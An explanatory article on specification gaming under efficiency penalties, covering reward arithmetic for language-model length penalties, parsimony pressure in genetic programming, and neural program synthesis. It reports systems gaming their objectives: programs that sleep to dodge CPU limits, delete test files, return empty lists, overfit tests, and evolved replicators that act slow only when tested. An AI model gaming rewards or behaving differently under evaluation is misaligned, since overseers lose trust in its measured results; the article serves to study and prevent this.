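# Specification gaming under length, compute and step penalties in reinforcement learning

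## What an efficiency penalty is and how it can be met without doing the task

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of surprising machine-learning results, gives the example of a household robot that earns reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it.

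An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and is now usually a neural network. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. For a language model, the task is given as a prompt, each action is the choice of the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the rollout ends when the model emits a stop marker. A grader, which may be a short program or another model, then scores the attempt. For mathematics problems, the grader usually compares the final answer with a stored one and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, regardless of the steps that led to it.

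Evolutionary methods keep a population of candidate solutions, often small computer programs, and give each a score called its fitness. They fill the next generation with altered copies of the candidates that scored best. Fitness plays the same role as reward in reinforcement learning. Both processes select on the score, so anything the designer wanted but left out of the score does not affect the result.

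Specification gaming comes from that gap. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and the reward rose with the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down instead of stacking it. Specification gaming is also called reward hacking. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" for exploits that a model learns in training and "specification gaming" for what it does once deployed, but Dharna and colleagues treat the two as synonyms.

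An efficiency penalty is a term in the reward or fitness that falls as length, computation, running time or number of steps rises. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) points out that a grader that scores only the final answer gives the same reward for 50 tokens as for 2,000, so nothing in training favours the shorter attempt. *PACE* (Feng, Wen et al., 2026) gives the example of the equation 8x + 9 = 23, which a standard language model solves in about 50 tokens, while a reasoning model, which writes out a long trace before answering, may use more than 1,000.

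*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) restates a 1999 result by Ng and colleagues that adding a bonus of the form γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Here φ gives every state a value, s and s′ are the states before and after an action, and γ is the discount on later rewards. Summed over a rollout with the same discount, these bonuses cancel except at the two ends, so they cannot favour one route over another. A penalty per token or per step does not cancel. It is meant to change which policy is best, but the new best policy may not be the one the designer intended.

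### Three forms of penalty

Write C for the grader's score, L for the length of the attempt and λ for the price of one unit of length. The simplest penalty subtracts the cost from every score:

R = C − λL

The penalty rate is the same for right and wrong attempts. Lee and colleagues tested a version that subtracted 0.3 from the reward when an attempt used the full token limit.

A correct-only penalty applies only to attempts the grader marks correct. In *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026), a correct answer earns 1 minus a small multiple of its length, and a wrong answer earns 0 regardless of length. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, also cap the penalty. They compare each correct answer's length with that of the other correct answers to the same prompt, map the result to a number between 0 and 1, and multiply it by a coefficient α below 1, so even a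 very long correct answer outscores a wrong one. Some direct evidence supports exempting wrong answers. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) compared a length reward on all answers with one on correct answers only, and the correct-only reward gave higher accuracy and shorter outputs. Some correct-only rewards can still discourage useful reasoning. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the model Metis-1.6, traces a decline to a correct-only length reward that pushed down valid derivations of 1,200 to 3,000 tokens.

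The third form is a hard cap. *ThinkPrune* (2025) cuts the output off at a fixed number of tokens and gives a reward of 1 if the remaining text contains a correct answer and 0 if it does not. The reward does not penalize tokens below the cap. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) gives −1 to any response that exceeds the cap, which is lower than the score for a wrong answer. A model near the cap therefore scores higher if it gives a wrong answer than if it keeps working and exceeds the cap.

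### When doing little wins

Take the subtracted form and suppose a policy can either work a problem through or take a shortcut. The full solution scores C₁ on average and has length L₁; the shortcut scores C₂ and has length L₂, both smaller. The shortcut earns more when

C₂ − λL₂ > C₁ − λL₁

which rearranges to

λ > (C₁ − C₂) / (L₁ − L₂)

So doing little wins once the price per token exceeds the score lost divided by the length saved.

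Suppose the full solution scores 1.0 in 1,000 tokens, and a guess among four options averages 0.25 in 10 tokens. The guess scores 0.75 less but uses 990 fewer tokens, so it earns more reward on average once the penalty exceeds 0.75/990, or about 0.00076 per token. With a penalty of 0.0005 per token, the full solution earns 0.5 and the guess averages 0.245. With a penalty of 0.001, the full solution earns 0 and the guess averages 0.24. This problem is easy to miss partly because a coefficient of 0.001 looks small.

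Feng and colleagues derive a special case. If the alternative to a correct solution of length L* is a failure of almost no length that scores 0, the coefficient has to stay below 1/L*, or the model does better by abandoning the problem. They conclude that a coefficient low enough for a problem that needs 10,000 tokens is too low to shorten the solution to an easy problem much, while one high enough to do so makes the model score better by abandoning the hard problem. The threshold is also lower for hard problems because the same amount of work raises the chance of success by less. If 1,000 tokens of work raise it only from 25% to 40%, the threshold in the worked example drops from 0.00076 to about 0.00015.

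The score for a wrong answer also changes the threshold. *GRPO-LEAD* (2025) objects that a guess can earn a reward while giving no answer earns nothing, so it scores wrong answers at −1. An attempt with probability P of being right then has an expected score of 2P − 1. A guess among four options is worth −0.5, and the penalty rate at which guessing outscores working through the problem doubles to about 0.0015.

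Penalizing only correct answers does not by itself change this arithmetic much. With the plain formula, 1 − λL for correct answers, the guess scores higher than the full solution at almost the same λ as before, because a correct guess is short and loses little to the penalty. A ceiling on the penalty helps more. In Arora and Zanette's version the full solution always keeps at least 1 − α, so a guess worth 0.25 can outscore it only if α exceeds 0.75, and the largest value they tried was 0.4. Every correct-only penalty also removes the reward for failing quickly. On a problem that the policy never solves, the subtracted form ranks a 10-token failure above a 1,000-token one, while the correct-only form scores both at 0. Under a hard cap on length, the guess outscores the full solution when the cap is shorter than the working the problem needs.

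The inequality shows which behaviour earns more reward, but training does not always lead to that behaviour. When Lee and colleagues trained a small model with their subtracted penalty, a wrong answer could never outscore a right one, yet accuracy on a 500-problem mathematics test fell from 88.8% to 68.0% and mean output fell from 5,553 tokens to 561. With the penalty applied to those test averages, the collapsed model scores about 0.66 and the original about 0.68, so the collapse probably did not even increase the reward. Lee and colleagues attribute it to group-relative training, which scores each attempt against others on the same prompt. Crossing the threshold is therefore a warning sign, but staying under it does not guarantee that training will avoid a collapse.

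### Four outcomes

A penalty that lowers the measured cost can have done so in four ways.

An efficiency penalty may produce a real saving, where the model still does the task but uses fewer resources. Arora and Zanette cut the reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter model on the MATH benchmark from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800 and lost 1% in accuracy. On easier grade-school problems, they saved about half the tokens at similar accuracy. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) used a hard cap and shortened outputs by more than 70% without a lasting loss of accuracy. They argue that earlier accuracy losses under caps came mainly from poor optimisation methods rather than the penalty itself.

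The system can also give up on the task. The grader then records most or all of its attempts as failures, but the smaller efficiency penalty makes up for some or all of the lost score. Feng and colleagues show a solution that a uniform length penalty shortened from 258 tokens to 28. The short version skips essential steps and gets the answer wrong.

A system can also pass the check without doing the work, so that the grader wrongly records a success. *SpecRL* (2026) trains models to write formal specifications, statements of what a piece of code must do, which a verifier then tries to prove. The specification "ensures true" requires nothing of the code, so it always verifies, and it could score higher than a serious attempt that the verifier rejects. *SpecRL* therefore had to set the score of such empty specifications to zero. It had no length penalty, but one would have made empty specifications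 more attractive because they are short.

Giving up and passing the check often both involve a degenerate solution, one that scores well mainly because it does almost nothing. Examples include an empty output, a bare guess or an immediate exit. The two outcomes differ in whether the grader accepts the output. A guess that is right one time in four is mostly giving up, but if the grader accepts any answer in the right format, the same guess passes the check.

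The last possibility is to distort the measurement, so that recorded resource use falls while actual use stays the same. The length penalty of Lee and colleagues counts the tokens in the reasoning trace. A model that moved its working from the trace into the final answer would lower that count without saving any tokens, though their published totals include both parts and would show that nothing was saved. Krakovna and colleagues call the general problem reward tampering, which can arise because a reward function has to sit on a physical machine, where an agent acting in the real world may be able to reach it.

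A short solution is not necessarily a sign of gaming. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) sampled several answers to each question and found that the shortest was correct for over 60% of questions. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* reports that accuracy peaks at an intermediate length, so shortening the output can help a model that exceeds that length and hurt one that does not. Gaming can also make outputs longer. When *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) rewarded longer reasoning, the model filled its output with repetitive nonsense up to the maximum length, and accuracy collapsed.

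Whether a short output counts as gaming depends on what the designer intended. For 8x + 9 = 23, a bare "1.75" is a real saving if the designer wanted only the answer, but it is gaming if the designer wanted working that a pupil could follow. The designer's intent also matters for the penalty weight λ. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) cites a formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, under which a stand-in reward is unhackable if raising it can never lower the true one. If a designer really valued 1,000 saved tokens as much as a right answer, the guess in the worked example would be acceptable, because the stand-in and the true reward would be the same. But designers almost always pick a λ that seems small and care about correctness far more than it implies. Krakovna and colleagues concede that unexpected solutions lie on a spectrum, from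 the flipped block to winning Go moves that astonished experts, with no objective way to tell the two kinds apart.

### Length of the program and length of the behaviour

Efficiency penalties can measure the length of a program or the length of its behaviour, which are easy to confuse. A program's length is the size of its text, which is fixed before it runs. The length of its behaviour is the number of steps it takes, tokens it writes or seconds it uses when it runs. A two-line program can loop forever, and a very long one that stores every answer in a table can reply almost at once.

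The easiest way to reduce an efficiency penalty without doing the task depends on what the penalty measures. A penalty on program length is lowest for the empty program, a penalty on running time favours an immediate exit, and a penalty on steps favours whatever ends the episode soonest. For most neural network policies, the designer fixes the number of weights before training, so a penalty per token changes only what the network does and cannot make the network smaller or simpler. When a network writes programs, each token is both a step in the network's behaviour and part of the program's text, so a penalty per token also penalises program length.

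Program length and running time also differ in how easy they are to falsify. Anyone with the program's text can count its length, but running time has to be measured while the program runs, on a machine the program may be able to influence.

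## Evolved programs selected for small size or low CPU use

Researchers in genetic programming, which evolves computer programs, were already penalising long programs in the 1990s. Their work on these penalties includes controlled experiments and a mathematical proof. The field also produced some of the best-known stories of specification gaming.

A program in genetic programming is usually a tree. Each leaf holds an input or a constant, and each inner node applies an operation to the values from the nodes below it. The tree for (x₁ AND x₂) OR x₃ has three leaves and two inner nodes, so its size is five.

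Badran and Rockett (2010), in *The Influence of Mutation on Population Dynamics in Multiobjective Genetic Programming*, followed a fairly typical procedure. One of their tasks was 6-parity, in which a program has to work out whether the number of ones among six input bits is odd or even. Six bits have 64 combinations, so a program's error is the number of those 64 cases it gets wrong. One version of their procedure went like this:

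1. Generate a population of 100 random trees and score each one.
2. Selection: copy the 34 best trees unchanged into the next generation, then draw parents for the other 66 places in a lottery that favours high-ranking trees.
3. Crossover: cut a branch from each of two parents and swap the branches.
4. Mutation (in some runs only): replace a branch of each child with a new random branch.
5. Score the new population and repeat for about 100 generations.

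Programs that evolve in this way tend to grow, and growth without a matching gain in fitness is called bloat. *Code Growth in Genetic Programming* (Soule, Foster and Dickinson, 1996) found that without some constraint the programs grew indefinitely, whether or not the growth improved their solutions. Most of the added code did nothing. When the researchers removed this non-functional code, the programs still grew, by adding code that would have done something if it had run but never ran. Only a penalty on longer programs kept their size bounded.

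In *Quadratic Bloat in Genetic Programming*, Langdon measured how fast programs grow. Over the first fifty generations, program size grew roughly as the number of generations raised to a power between 1.2 and 1.5. Langdon had predicted that the power would approach 2, so that programs would become a hundred times as large over ten times as many generations. Runs of up to 600 generations reached that rate on continuous problems. Once programs reached a size of around 1,000,000, swapping branches hardly disrupted them, and the population had effectively stopped changing.

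Designers have good reasons to penalise size. Running the candidate programs usually takes most of the computing time, and large trees take longer to run. Bloat also leads the search into useless regions and makes the results hard to read. Many researchers believe that large trees also do worse on new data, though the evidence below is mixed.

### Four forms of parsimony pressure

Write f(p) for how well program p does the task, s(p) for its size and λ for the price of one node. Linear parsimony pressure subtracts the price of the nodes from the score:

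F(p) = f(p) − λs(p)

This is the subtracted penalty from the previous section, applied to nodes instead of tokens, and the designer again has to find a good λ by trial and error. On 6-parity, a tree with a single input node gets 32 of the 64 cases right. The smallest perfect tree joins six inputs with five exclusive-or operations, so it has eleven nodes and gets all 64 right. The single input scores higher only if 32 − λ > 64 − 11λ, so λ must be above 3.2 correct cases per node. A λ of 0.1 would seem far too small to favor the single input.

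But a perfect tree has to evolve from worse ones. Any tree that leaves out an input gets exactly 32 of the 64 cases right, because flipping the missing bit changes the correct answer but not the tree's output. With two-input operations, a tree needs at least eleven nodes to include all six inputs. Every smaller tree therefore scores the same as a single leaf before the penalty, and any λ above zero gives the single leaf the best score among them. A penalty far too small to make the degenerate solution the best overall can still give it a better score than the incomplete trees from which a good solution might evolve.

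Lexicographic parsimony pressure, which Badran and Rockett credit to Luke and Panait, avoids the choice of λ. Program p beats program q if

f(p) > f(q), or f(p) = f(q) and s(p) < s(q)

Under this rule, a smaller program can never beat a more accurate one, since size only breaks ties, but the rule has little effect when ties are rare. *Lexi2* applies the same idea to lexicase selection, which chooses parents by their results on individual training cases. When several programs solve all the selected cases, *Lexi2* selects the smallest, and it chooses at random only if a tie remains.

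Covariant parsimony pressure sets λ from the population itself. If programs become parents in proportion to their fitness F, and crossover and mutation leave the average size unchanged, the expected change in average size over one generation is

Cov(s, F) / F̄

where F̄ is the average fitness and Cov(s, F) is the covariance, which is positive when larger programs tend to be fitter. Substituting F = f − λs turns the numerator into Cov(s, f) − λVar(s), where Var(s) is the variance of program size. This is zero when

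λ = Cov(s, f) / Var(s)

The penalty per node, λ, is then the slope of the best-fit line through a plot of performance against size. If programs in the current population get 0.2 more cases right, on average, for each extra node, λ is 0.2. The algorithm recalculates λ every generation, which keeps the expected average size constant. If smaller programs perform better, λ becomes negative and the algorithm rewards extra nodes.

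The fourth form treats size as a second objective instead of adding it to the score. Program p dominates program q if p is at least as good on both error and size and strictly better on at least one. The programs that no other program dominates form the Pareto front, which ranges from small and inaccurate to large and accurate, and selection favours programs on or near it. This form doesn't need a coefficient either. But a tree can't have fewer than one node, so no larger tree can dominate the best single-node tree, even if that tree does the task badly.

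### When the population shrinks to single nodes

Size penalties often make the average result worse. Soule and Foster, in *Effects of Code Growth and Parsimony Pressure* (1998), argue that this average is misleading because the poor results of populations that fail hide those of populations that accommodate the penalty successfully. They propose using the relationship between program size and performance within a population as a partial warning sign of failure. This is close to the quantity that covariant pressure uses to set λ. When a penalty is tested, a modest drop in the mean could therefore come from a small loss in every run or a complete failure in a few, and these call for different remedies.

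Early results with size as a second objective were good. In *Reducing Bloat and Promoting Diversity using Multi-Objective Methods*, de Jong, Watson and Pollack (2001) added one objective for small size and another for diversity, which rewards programs for differing from the rest of the population. Their method solved parity problems with three, four and five inputs efficiently compared with published results for basic genetic programming, and it found what they believed to be the smallest possible solutions. Programs stayed small throughout the search, and the population stayed diverse even though only undominated programs survived.

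The collapse appears in a 2003 follow-up by de Jong and Pollack, which Badran and Rockett describe as having three series of experiments. The first used only crossover, and the population quickly turned into single-node trees. The second added mutation and a mechanism that kept the programs' behaviour diverse, and the third also kept their structure diverse. The population did not collapse in either of these. De Jong and Pollack reasoned that lowering the error requires search, while lowering the size only requires selecting smaller trees, and they concluded that the method needs explicit protection for diversity.

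Badran and Rockett doubted this conclusion, partly because their own multi-objective runs had worked for years without such protection. Reviewers had cited the 2003 paper against them, and one said that multi-objective methods "do not work". Badran and Rockett noticed that the second series had introduced mutation and diversity protection together, so it could not show which of the two had prevented the collapse.

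They therefore tested mutation by itself. With crossover alone, all of the many repeated runs on 6-parity collapsed, within about ten generations in one configuration. No runs collapsed when they mutated every child and used no diversity protection. The result held for two kinds of crossover, two kinds of mutation and two ways of replacing the population, and on four standard classification datasets, including one on liver disorders and one on breast cancer.

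When crossover picks the root of one parent and a leaf of the other, one of the children is a single leaf. No program is smaller, so that child ranks highly and is likely to become a parent. Two single-leaf parents can produce only single-leaf children, so without mutation, a population made up entirely of single leaves can never recover. Mutation at the root replaces the single leaf with a larger random tree. The population survived when Badran and Rockett allowed mutation only at the root, but collapsed when they allowed it everywhere except the root. It partially collapsed when they mutated only a quarter, half or three quarters of the children.

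Badran and Rockett also tried a more obvious repair, rejecting trees below a minimum depth without using mutation, but it failed. The population collapsed to exactly the minimum depth, so when the minimum was five levels, every tree had five levels. A larger minimum might happen to permit a useful program, but the search would still have stopped exploring alternatives.

A collapsed population is an example of what the previous section called giving up on the task. A single leaf belongs on the Pareto front because it is the smallest program and the designer asked for a range of trade-offs, but the search fails when copies of it crowd out all other programs. Newer algorithms still have this problem. In NSGA-II, a widely used multi-objective method, small programs can flood the population, partly because they rarely produce more accurate offspring.

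With enough mutation, the same size objective worked as its designers intended. Badran and Rockett varied the depth of the random branches that mutation inserted. On the liver dataset, in one configuration, branches of depth 2 gave an average tree size of about 6 nodes and a run time of 12 seconds, while branches of depth 10 gave about 426 nodes and 862 seconds. The best trees misclassified 26.7% of the test cases with depth 2 and 25.6% with depth 10, and they found no statistically significant difference in test error between any of their configurations. The small trees therefore saved computation here, but this comparison doesn't support the belief that smaller trees do better on new data. De Jong and Pollack likewise reported that, on three test problems, their size control greatly reduced bloat and reached better fitness for the same amount of computation.

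### A proof that breaking ties by size can block progress

Lexicographic pressure can permanently stop a search, as Kötzing, Lagodzinski and colleagues (2018) prove in *Destructiveness of Lexicographic Parsimony Pressure and Alleviation by a Concatenation Crossover*. It looks like the safest of the four forms because it never gives up accuracy to save size.

Their test problems are variants of MAJORITY, an artificial problem simple enough to analyse exactly. There are n variables. Each leaf of a tree is either a positive copy of some variable, written xᵢ, or a negative copy, and the arrangement of the leaves makes no difference. In plain MAJORITY, a variable counts as expressed if the tree has at least one positive copy of it and at least as many positive copies as negative ones. The fitness is the number of expressed variables. The variant called +c-MAJORITY asks for a margin: variable i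 is expressed only if

(positive copies of xᵢ) ≥ (negative copies of xᵢ) + c

The search algorithm keeps one tree at a time. At each step it inserts a random leaf, deletes one or replaces one with another, and keeps the new tree if it is at least as good as the old one. With lexicographic pressure, the larger of two equally fit trees counts as worse.

When c = 2, a variable with no copies in the tree needs two positive copies before the fitness rises. Inserting the first copy makes the tree one leaf larger without raising the fitness, so the algorithm rejects it before a second can be added. Substitution can help for a while because it changes a leaf without changing the tree's size, but it needs a spare leaf to convert, and deletion steadily removes the spare leaves. Once every remaining leaf is needed for a variable that is already expressed, no single step can produce a different tree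 that is as good or better. The expected time to reach the best solution is then infinite.

Letting the algorithm add c leaves in one step would not help much, since the chance that all of them are positive copies of the right variable is only on the order of 1/nᶜ. Without the size rule, the tree can collect leaves that seem useless until two of them match. Kötzing and colleagues found in experiments that the search then solves +c-MAJORITY efficiently, but they have no proof for this case.

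The 6-parity problem has a wider plateau of the same kind. All trees with fewer than eleven nodes get 32 cases right, so breaking ties by size always favors the smallest of them.

The negative result depends on the margin, since the search is efficient on plain MAJORITY with or without the size rule. In another variant, 2/3-SuperMajority, a variable is expressed if at least two thirds of its copies are positive, and larger majorities earn a bonus, so the score rewards growth. Kötzing and colleagues prove that the search fails on this variant without the size rule, because of bloat, and succeeds efficiently with it.

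They also offer a way to keep the size rule on all three of their variants. Their algorithm maintains a population, joins two whole trees under a new root and prunes the result with the same size-controlled local search. One parent can bring all the copies of a variable that the other parent lacks, so fitness rises in a single move. This crossover is much cruder than the ones in practical use, and the test problems are artificial, so the proof does not show how often real problems have such plateaus. It does show that a size preference can cause harm even when a smaller program is never chosen over a more accurate one. The blocked search is not a case of specification gaming, since the tree stays at a mediocre score and exploits nothing.

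### The GenProg stories

The most widely told cases come from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018). Its organisers called for submissions on the field's mailing lists and selected 32 anecdotes from the 90 they received. Everyone behind a selected submission became a co-author. The anecdotes describe particular projects, without counts of runs or comparison conditions. They can show that a behaviour is possible, but not how common it is, because the collection contains only the most surprising submissions.

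Three of the stories concern GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by genetic programming. The user supplies a set of tests, and a candidate's fitness is the number it passes. The account has the backing of two of GenProg's developers, Westley Weimer and Stephanie Forrest, who are among the collection's co-authors.

In one project, researchers tried to prevent runaway computation with a fitness function that limited how much CPU time a program could use. GenProg evolved programs that slept forever. The processor does no work for a program while it sleeps, so these programs used almost no CPU time but never finished. Under the classification in the previous section, this is a distorted measurement, because the limit was meant to catch programs that run indefinitely and it missed these. A limit on elapsed time would have caught them.

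Lehman and colleagues do not explain how a program that never finished could score well on the tests. Perhaps the original program exceeded the CPU limit and failed anyway, so sleeping only had to avoid a penalty. In that case, the limit was the main cause. Or perhaps the test harness scored missing answers leniently, in which case the tests contributed at least as much as the limit.

The sorting case is a useful control because it involved no efficiency penalty. MIT Lincoln Labs evaluated GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order. A test that compared the output with the input would have caught the missing numbers.

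A third project, which also reported no penalty for resource use, based fitness on the difference between a program's output and the correct output stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores although they were plainly still broken. One program had deleted the text files when it ran, and with the files gone, the test function gave every program a perfect score.

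In two of the three cases the flaw lay entirely in the test, so it is hard to blame efficiency penalties for GenProg's behaviour in general. An empty list passes every test that a proper sort passes, so even the smallest penalty on length or time would have favoured it, but GenProg produced it without one. The limit did contribute to the sleeping programs, because it gave the researchers a second quantity to measure, and that measurement had its own flaw. According to Lehman and colleagues, better fitness functions or bans on certain operations eventually led to properly repaired programs in all three cases.

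In another anecdote from the collection, a measurement failed in a similar way when the researcher selected against speed. Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving faster replication. He put each mutant in an isolated test environment and eliminated it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady for a while and then rose again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when those inputs appeared, so they looked slow in the test but ran fast outside it. Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal ones. Programs evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their replication, so a fraction of them passed the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent in the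 real environment and removing any program that outpaced its ancestors.

### Soft robots that shrank without a size penalty

Lehman and colleagues also describe work by Nick Cheney and others, who evolved the bodies of simulated soft robots for locomotion. Each body was made of cells, and the simulator advanced time in small steps. To save computation, the simulator estimated the step size needed from the number of cells. It used shorter steps for bodies with more cells, which it treated as less stable, and longer steps for bodies with fewer cells.

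The robots evolved to have only a few cells. The simulator's time steps were so long that the lowest cells could sink into the ground between steps, before it detected a collision. The simulator then pushed them back out with a strong upward force. Repeated many times, this made the robot vibrate and drift quickly across the ground, using energy created by the simulation error.

The robots were selected for movement, and their bodies became tiny because a small body made the simulation less accurate in a way that helped them. Lehman and colleagues describe no penalty on cells in the fitness function, so this was not parsimony pressure. The simulator had a rule for saving computation, but the robots gained nothing from the saving itself. Selection for movement favoured small size only indirectly, and it would not have done so in an accurate simulator.

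The soft-robot researchers had no size penalty to weaken, so they changed the calculation of the time step to reduce sinking into the ground, increased the damping on contact and raised the minimum body size. A similar minimum had failed in Badran and Rockett's experiments, where small size itself improved rank and the population settled at whatever minimum they set. In the soft robots, a larger body also forced the simulator to take shorter steps, which removed much of the advantage of being small.

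## Neural networks rewarded for writing short programs

A neural network can also search for short programs. *Neural Program Synthesis with Priority Queue Training* (Abolafia, Norouzi and colleagues, 2018) trained a network to write code and compared it with a genetic algorithm. In a separate run, the network received a bonus for shorter programs. The work predates language models that write useful code, and its network was tiny and started from random weights.

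The network wrote programs in BF, a language of eight one-character commands. A BF program works on a row of memory cells that all start at 0, using a pointer that starts at the first cell.

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| `>` | Move the pointer one cell right |
| `<` | Move the pointer one cell left |
| `+` | Add 1 to the current cell |
| `-` | Subtract 1 from the current cell |
| `.` | Write the current cell to the output |
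| `,` | Read the next input value into the current cell |
| `[` | Jump past the matching `]` if the current cell is 0 |
| `]` | Jump back to the matching `[` if the current cell is not 0 |

In the version of BF that Abolafia and colleagues used, `,` reads 0 once the input has run out, and `<` does nothing at the first cell. They chose BF partly because nearly any string of characters will run. The only possible syntax error is an unmatched bracket, which their interpreter could ignore.

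### How the network learned

The network was recurrent: it wrote one character at a time and fed each character back in before choosing the next. It never saw the task's inputs. Abolafia and colleagues trained a separate network for each task and kept the best program found during training. The network was therefore a search method, like the genetic algorithm, and only the program it found had to work on new inputs.

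They trained the network in two ways, separately and together. The policy gradient method samples a batch of N programs, runs each one on the tests to get its reward r, and changes the network's weights in the direction

(1/N) Σ (rᵢ − b) ∇ log π(Pᵢ)

Here π(Pᵢ) is the probability that the network writes program Pᵢ, ∇ gives the change in weights that raises that probability fastest, and b is a running average of recent rewards. If b is 0.4, a program that earns 0.9 becomes more likely and one that earns 0.1 becomes less likely. The network is rewarded only after it finishes the program, so every character gets the same credit, including the useless ones.

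Priority queue training keeps a list of the ten best distinct programs found so far. It trains the network to make those ten more likely, samples new programs, updates the list and repeats. A network trained by policy gradient alone can stop producing a good program that it found by chance. The queue keeps such a program until better ones replace it, much as some evolutionary methods copy their best programs unchanged into the next generation. The same rule applies to programs that pass the tests by a shortcut.

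The reward gave partial credit for each test, based on how much closer the program's output was to the correct answer than an empty output would be, so an empty output scored 0. Abolafia and colleagues scaled the total to lie roughly between −1 and 1, and gave a negative reward to any program that ran for more than 5,000 steps.

When they wanted short programs, they changed the reward to

R + 1 − |P| / MaxProgramLength

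where R is the score on the tests and |P| is the number of characters in the program. Every program gets the constant 1, whether it is right or wrong, so this is the subtracted penalty from the first section with λ = 1/MaxProgramLength.

If the maximum is 100 characters and a perfect program scores R = 1, each character lowers the total by 0.01. The empty program earns 0 + 1 = 1, and a perfect program of 13 characters earns 1 + 0.87 = 1.87. A perfect program that used all 100 characters would only tie with the empty one, so the empty program can't be the best if any solution is shorter than the limit. Partial credit also helps during the search, because it can make up for the length penalty on an incomplete program. On the 6-parity problem, an incomplete tree earned no extra reward to offset its size.

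### The comparison with a genetic algorithm

Abolafia and colleagues compared the methods on 26 tasks, such as reversing a list or adding two numbers. They ran each method 25 times on each task, with a limit of 20 million programs per run. Most tasks had 16 training tests, and a run succeeded if it found a program that passed them all. They then ran the successful programs on held-out tests, for a total of 1,000 tests per task. The table gives the average number of runs out of 25 that succeeded on the training tests, the average number whose programs also passed the held-out tests, and the second number as a share of the first.

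| Method | Passed training tests | Passed held-out tests | Share that generalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 2.5 | 1.0 | 40% |
| Genetic algorithm | 8.6 | 4.3 | 50% |
| Policy gradient | 3.3 | 1.5 | 45% |
| Priority queue | 13.0 | 5.7 | 44% |
| Policy gradient and priority queue | 12.9 | 5.4 | 42% |

A program that passes its tests but fails on other inputs has overfitted to the tests. It passes the check without doing the work, as described in the first section. More than half of the successes from priority queue training were overfitted programs.

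Length pressure did not cause any of this overfitting. The reward had no length bonus, and every program in the comparison was 100 characters long because the genetic algorithm was best suited to programs of a fixed length. Programs that needed fewer characters were padded with code such as `+-`, which adds 1 and then subtracts it. The comparison therefore shows that search against 16 tests produces a lot of overfitting without a reward for short programs, but it can't show whether such a reward makes overfitting more or less common.

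The comparison is also weak evidence that evolved programs generalise better than those a network writes. The gap between 50% and 44% is small, and one of the genetic algorithm's figures looks like a misprint. The task of printing HELLO has only one test, but the published table lists 12 successes for the genetic algorithm in training and 16 on the held-out tests. If both figures should be 12, the algorithm's share falls from 50% to 48%.

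The methods also solved different tasks. On five tasks where almost no successes generalised, priority queue training had 106 successes, of which one passed the held-out tests, and the genetic algorithm had 52, of which two passed. Without those tasks, about 64% of each method's successes generalised. Dropping tasks after seeing the results proves little, but it shows how much the averages depend on the mix of tasks.

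One of the five tasks was remove-char, in which the program must output its input with all the 1s removed. The genetic algorithm and the three neural methods found programs that passed the training tests in a total of 51 runs, but none of these programs passed the held-out tests.

### The programs written for a length bonus

In the separate run, Abolafia and colleagues added the length bonus and let the network decide when to end a program. They combined policy gradient with the priority queue, trained once on each task and raised the limit from 20 million programs to 500 million. Training continued after the first solution so that the network could shorten it. They published solutions for 17 tasks, and none is degenerate, such as an empty program. They inspected the programs by hand and marked the ones that overfit.

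The program that *Neural Program Synthesis with Priority Queue Training* gives for remove-char is `,-[+.,-]+[,.]`. On the input 2, 1, 3 it works like this:

1. `,-` reads 2 and subtracts 1. The cell holds 1, so the first loop starts.
2. `+.` restores the 2 and writes it. `,-` then reads 1 and subtracts 1, which leaves 0 and ends the loop.
3. `+` sets the cell to 1 so that the second loop can start.
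4. `[,.]` copies whatever is left of the input. It writes 3, then reads and writes a final 0 and stops.

The output is 2, 3 and a 0 that marks the end. On the input 2, 1, 3, 1, the program runs the same way until the second loop, which copies without checking for 1s. It writes 2, 3, 1, dropping only the first 1. The paper's appendix defines the task as removing all 1s, so this is a failure.

The program also runs forever if the input contains no 1, because its first loop never reaches 0, and this would have earned it a negative reward. It is correct only when the input contains exactly one 1. Abolafia and colleagues wrote a few tests for this task by hand, and if the program passed them all, every test must have contained exactly one 1.

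The length bonus does not explain why the program stops checking after the first 1, because a correct program can be just as short. For example, `,[-[+.[-]],].` removes every 1 and also has 13 characters. It subtracts 1 from each value, and if anything remains, it restores the value, writes it and clears the cell. Both programs pass any test with exactly one 1 and earn the same bonus, so the reward could not favour either.

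In another task, cascade, the bonus for short programs favoured the right answer. The program has to repeat each value according to its position, so that 4, 7, 9 becomes 4, 7, 7, 9, 9, 9. The published 36-character solution spells out the number of copies for the early positions, then writes six copies of the sixth value and of every value after it. Abolafia and colleagues note that it is correct only for inputs of up to six values and that the tests did not include longer inputs.

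A program that keeps a count, `,[>+[<.>->+<]>[-<+>]<<,].`, is much shorter, at 25 characters. It works for lists of up to 19 values. Beyond that, the count wraps around because numbers in this task only run from 0 to 19. With a limit of 100 characters, its reward would have been 0.11 higher than the published program's. The search did not find it in 500 million attempts.

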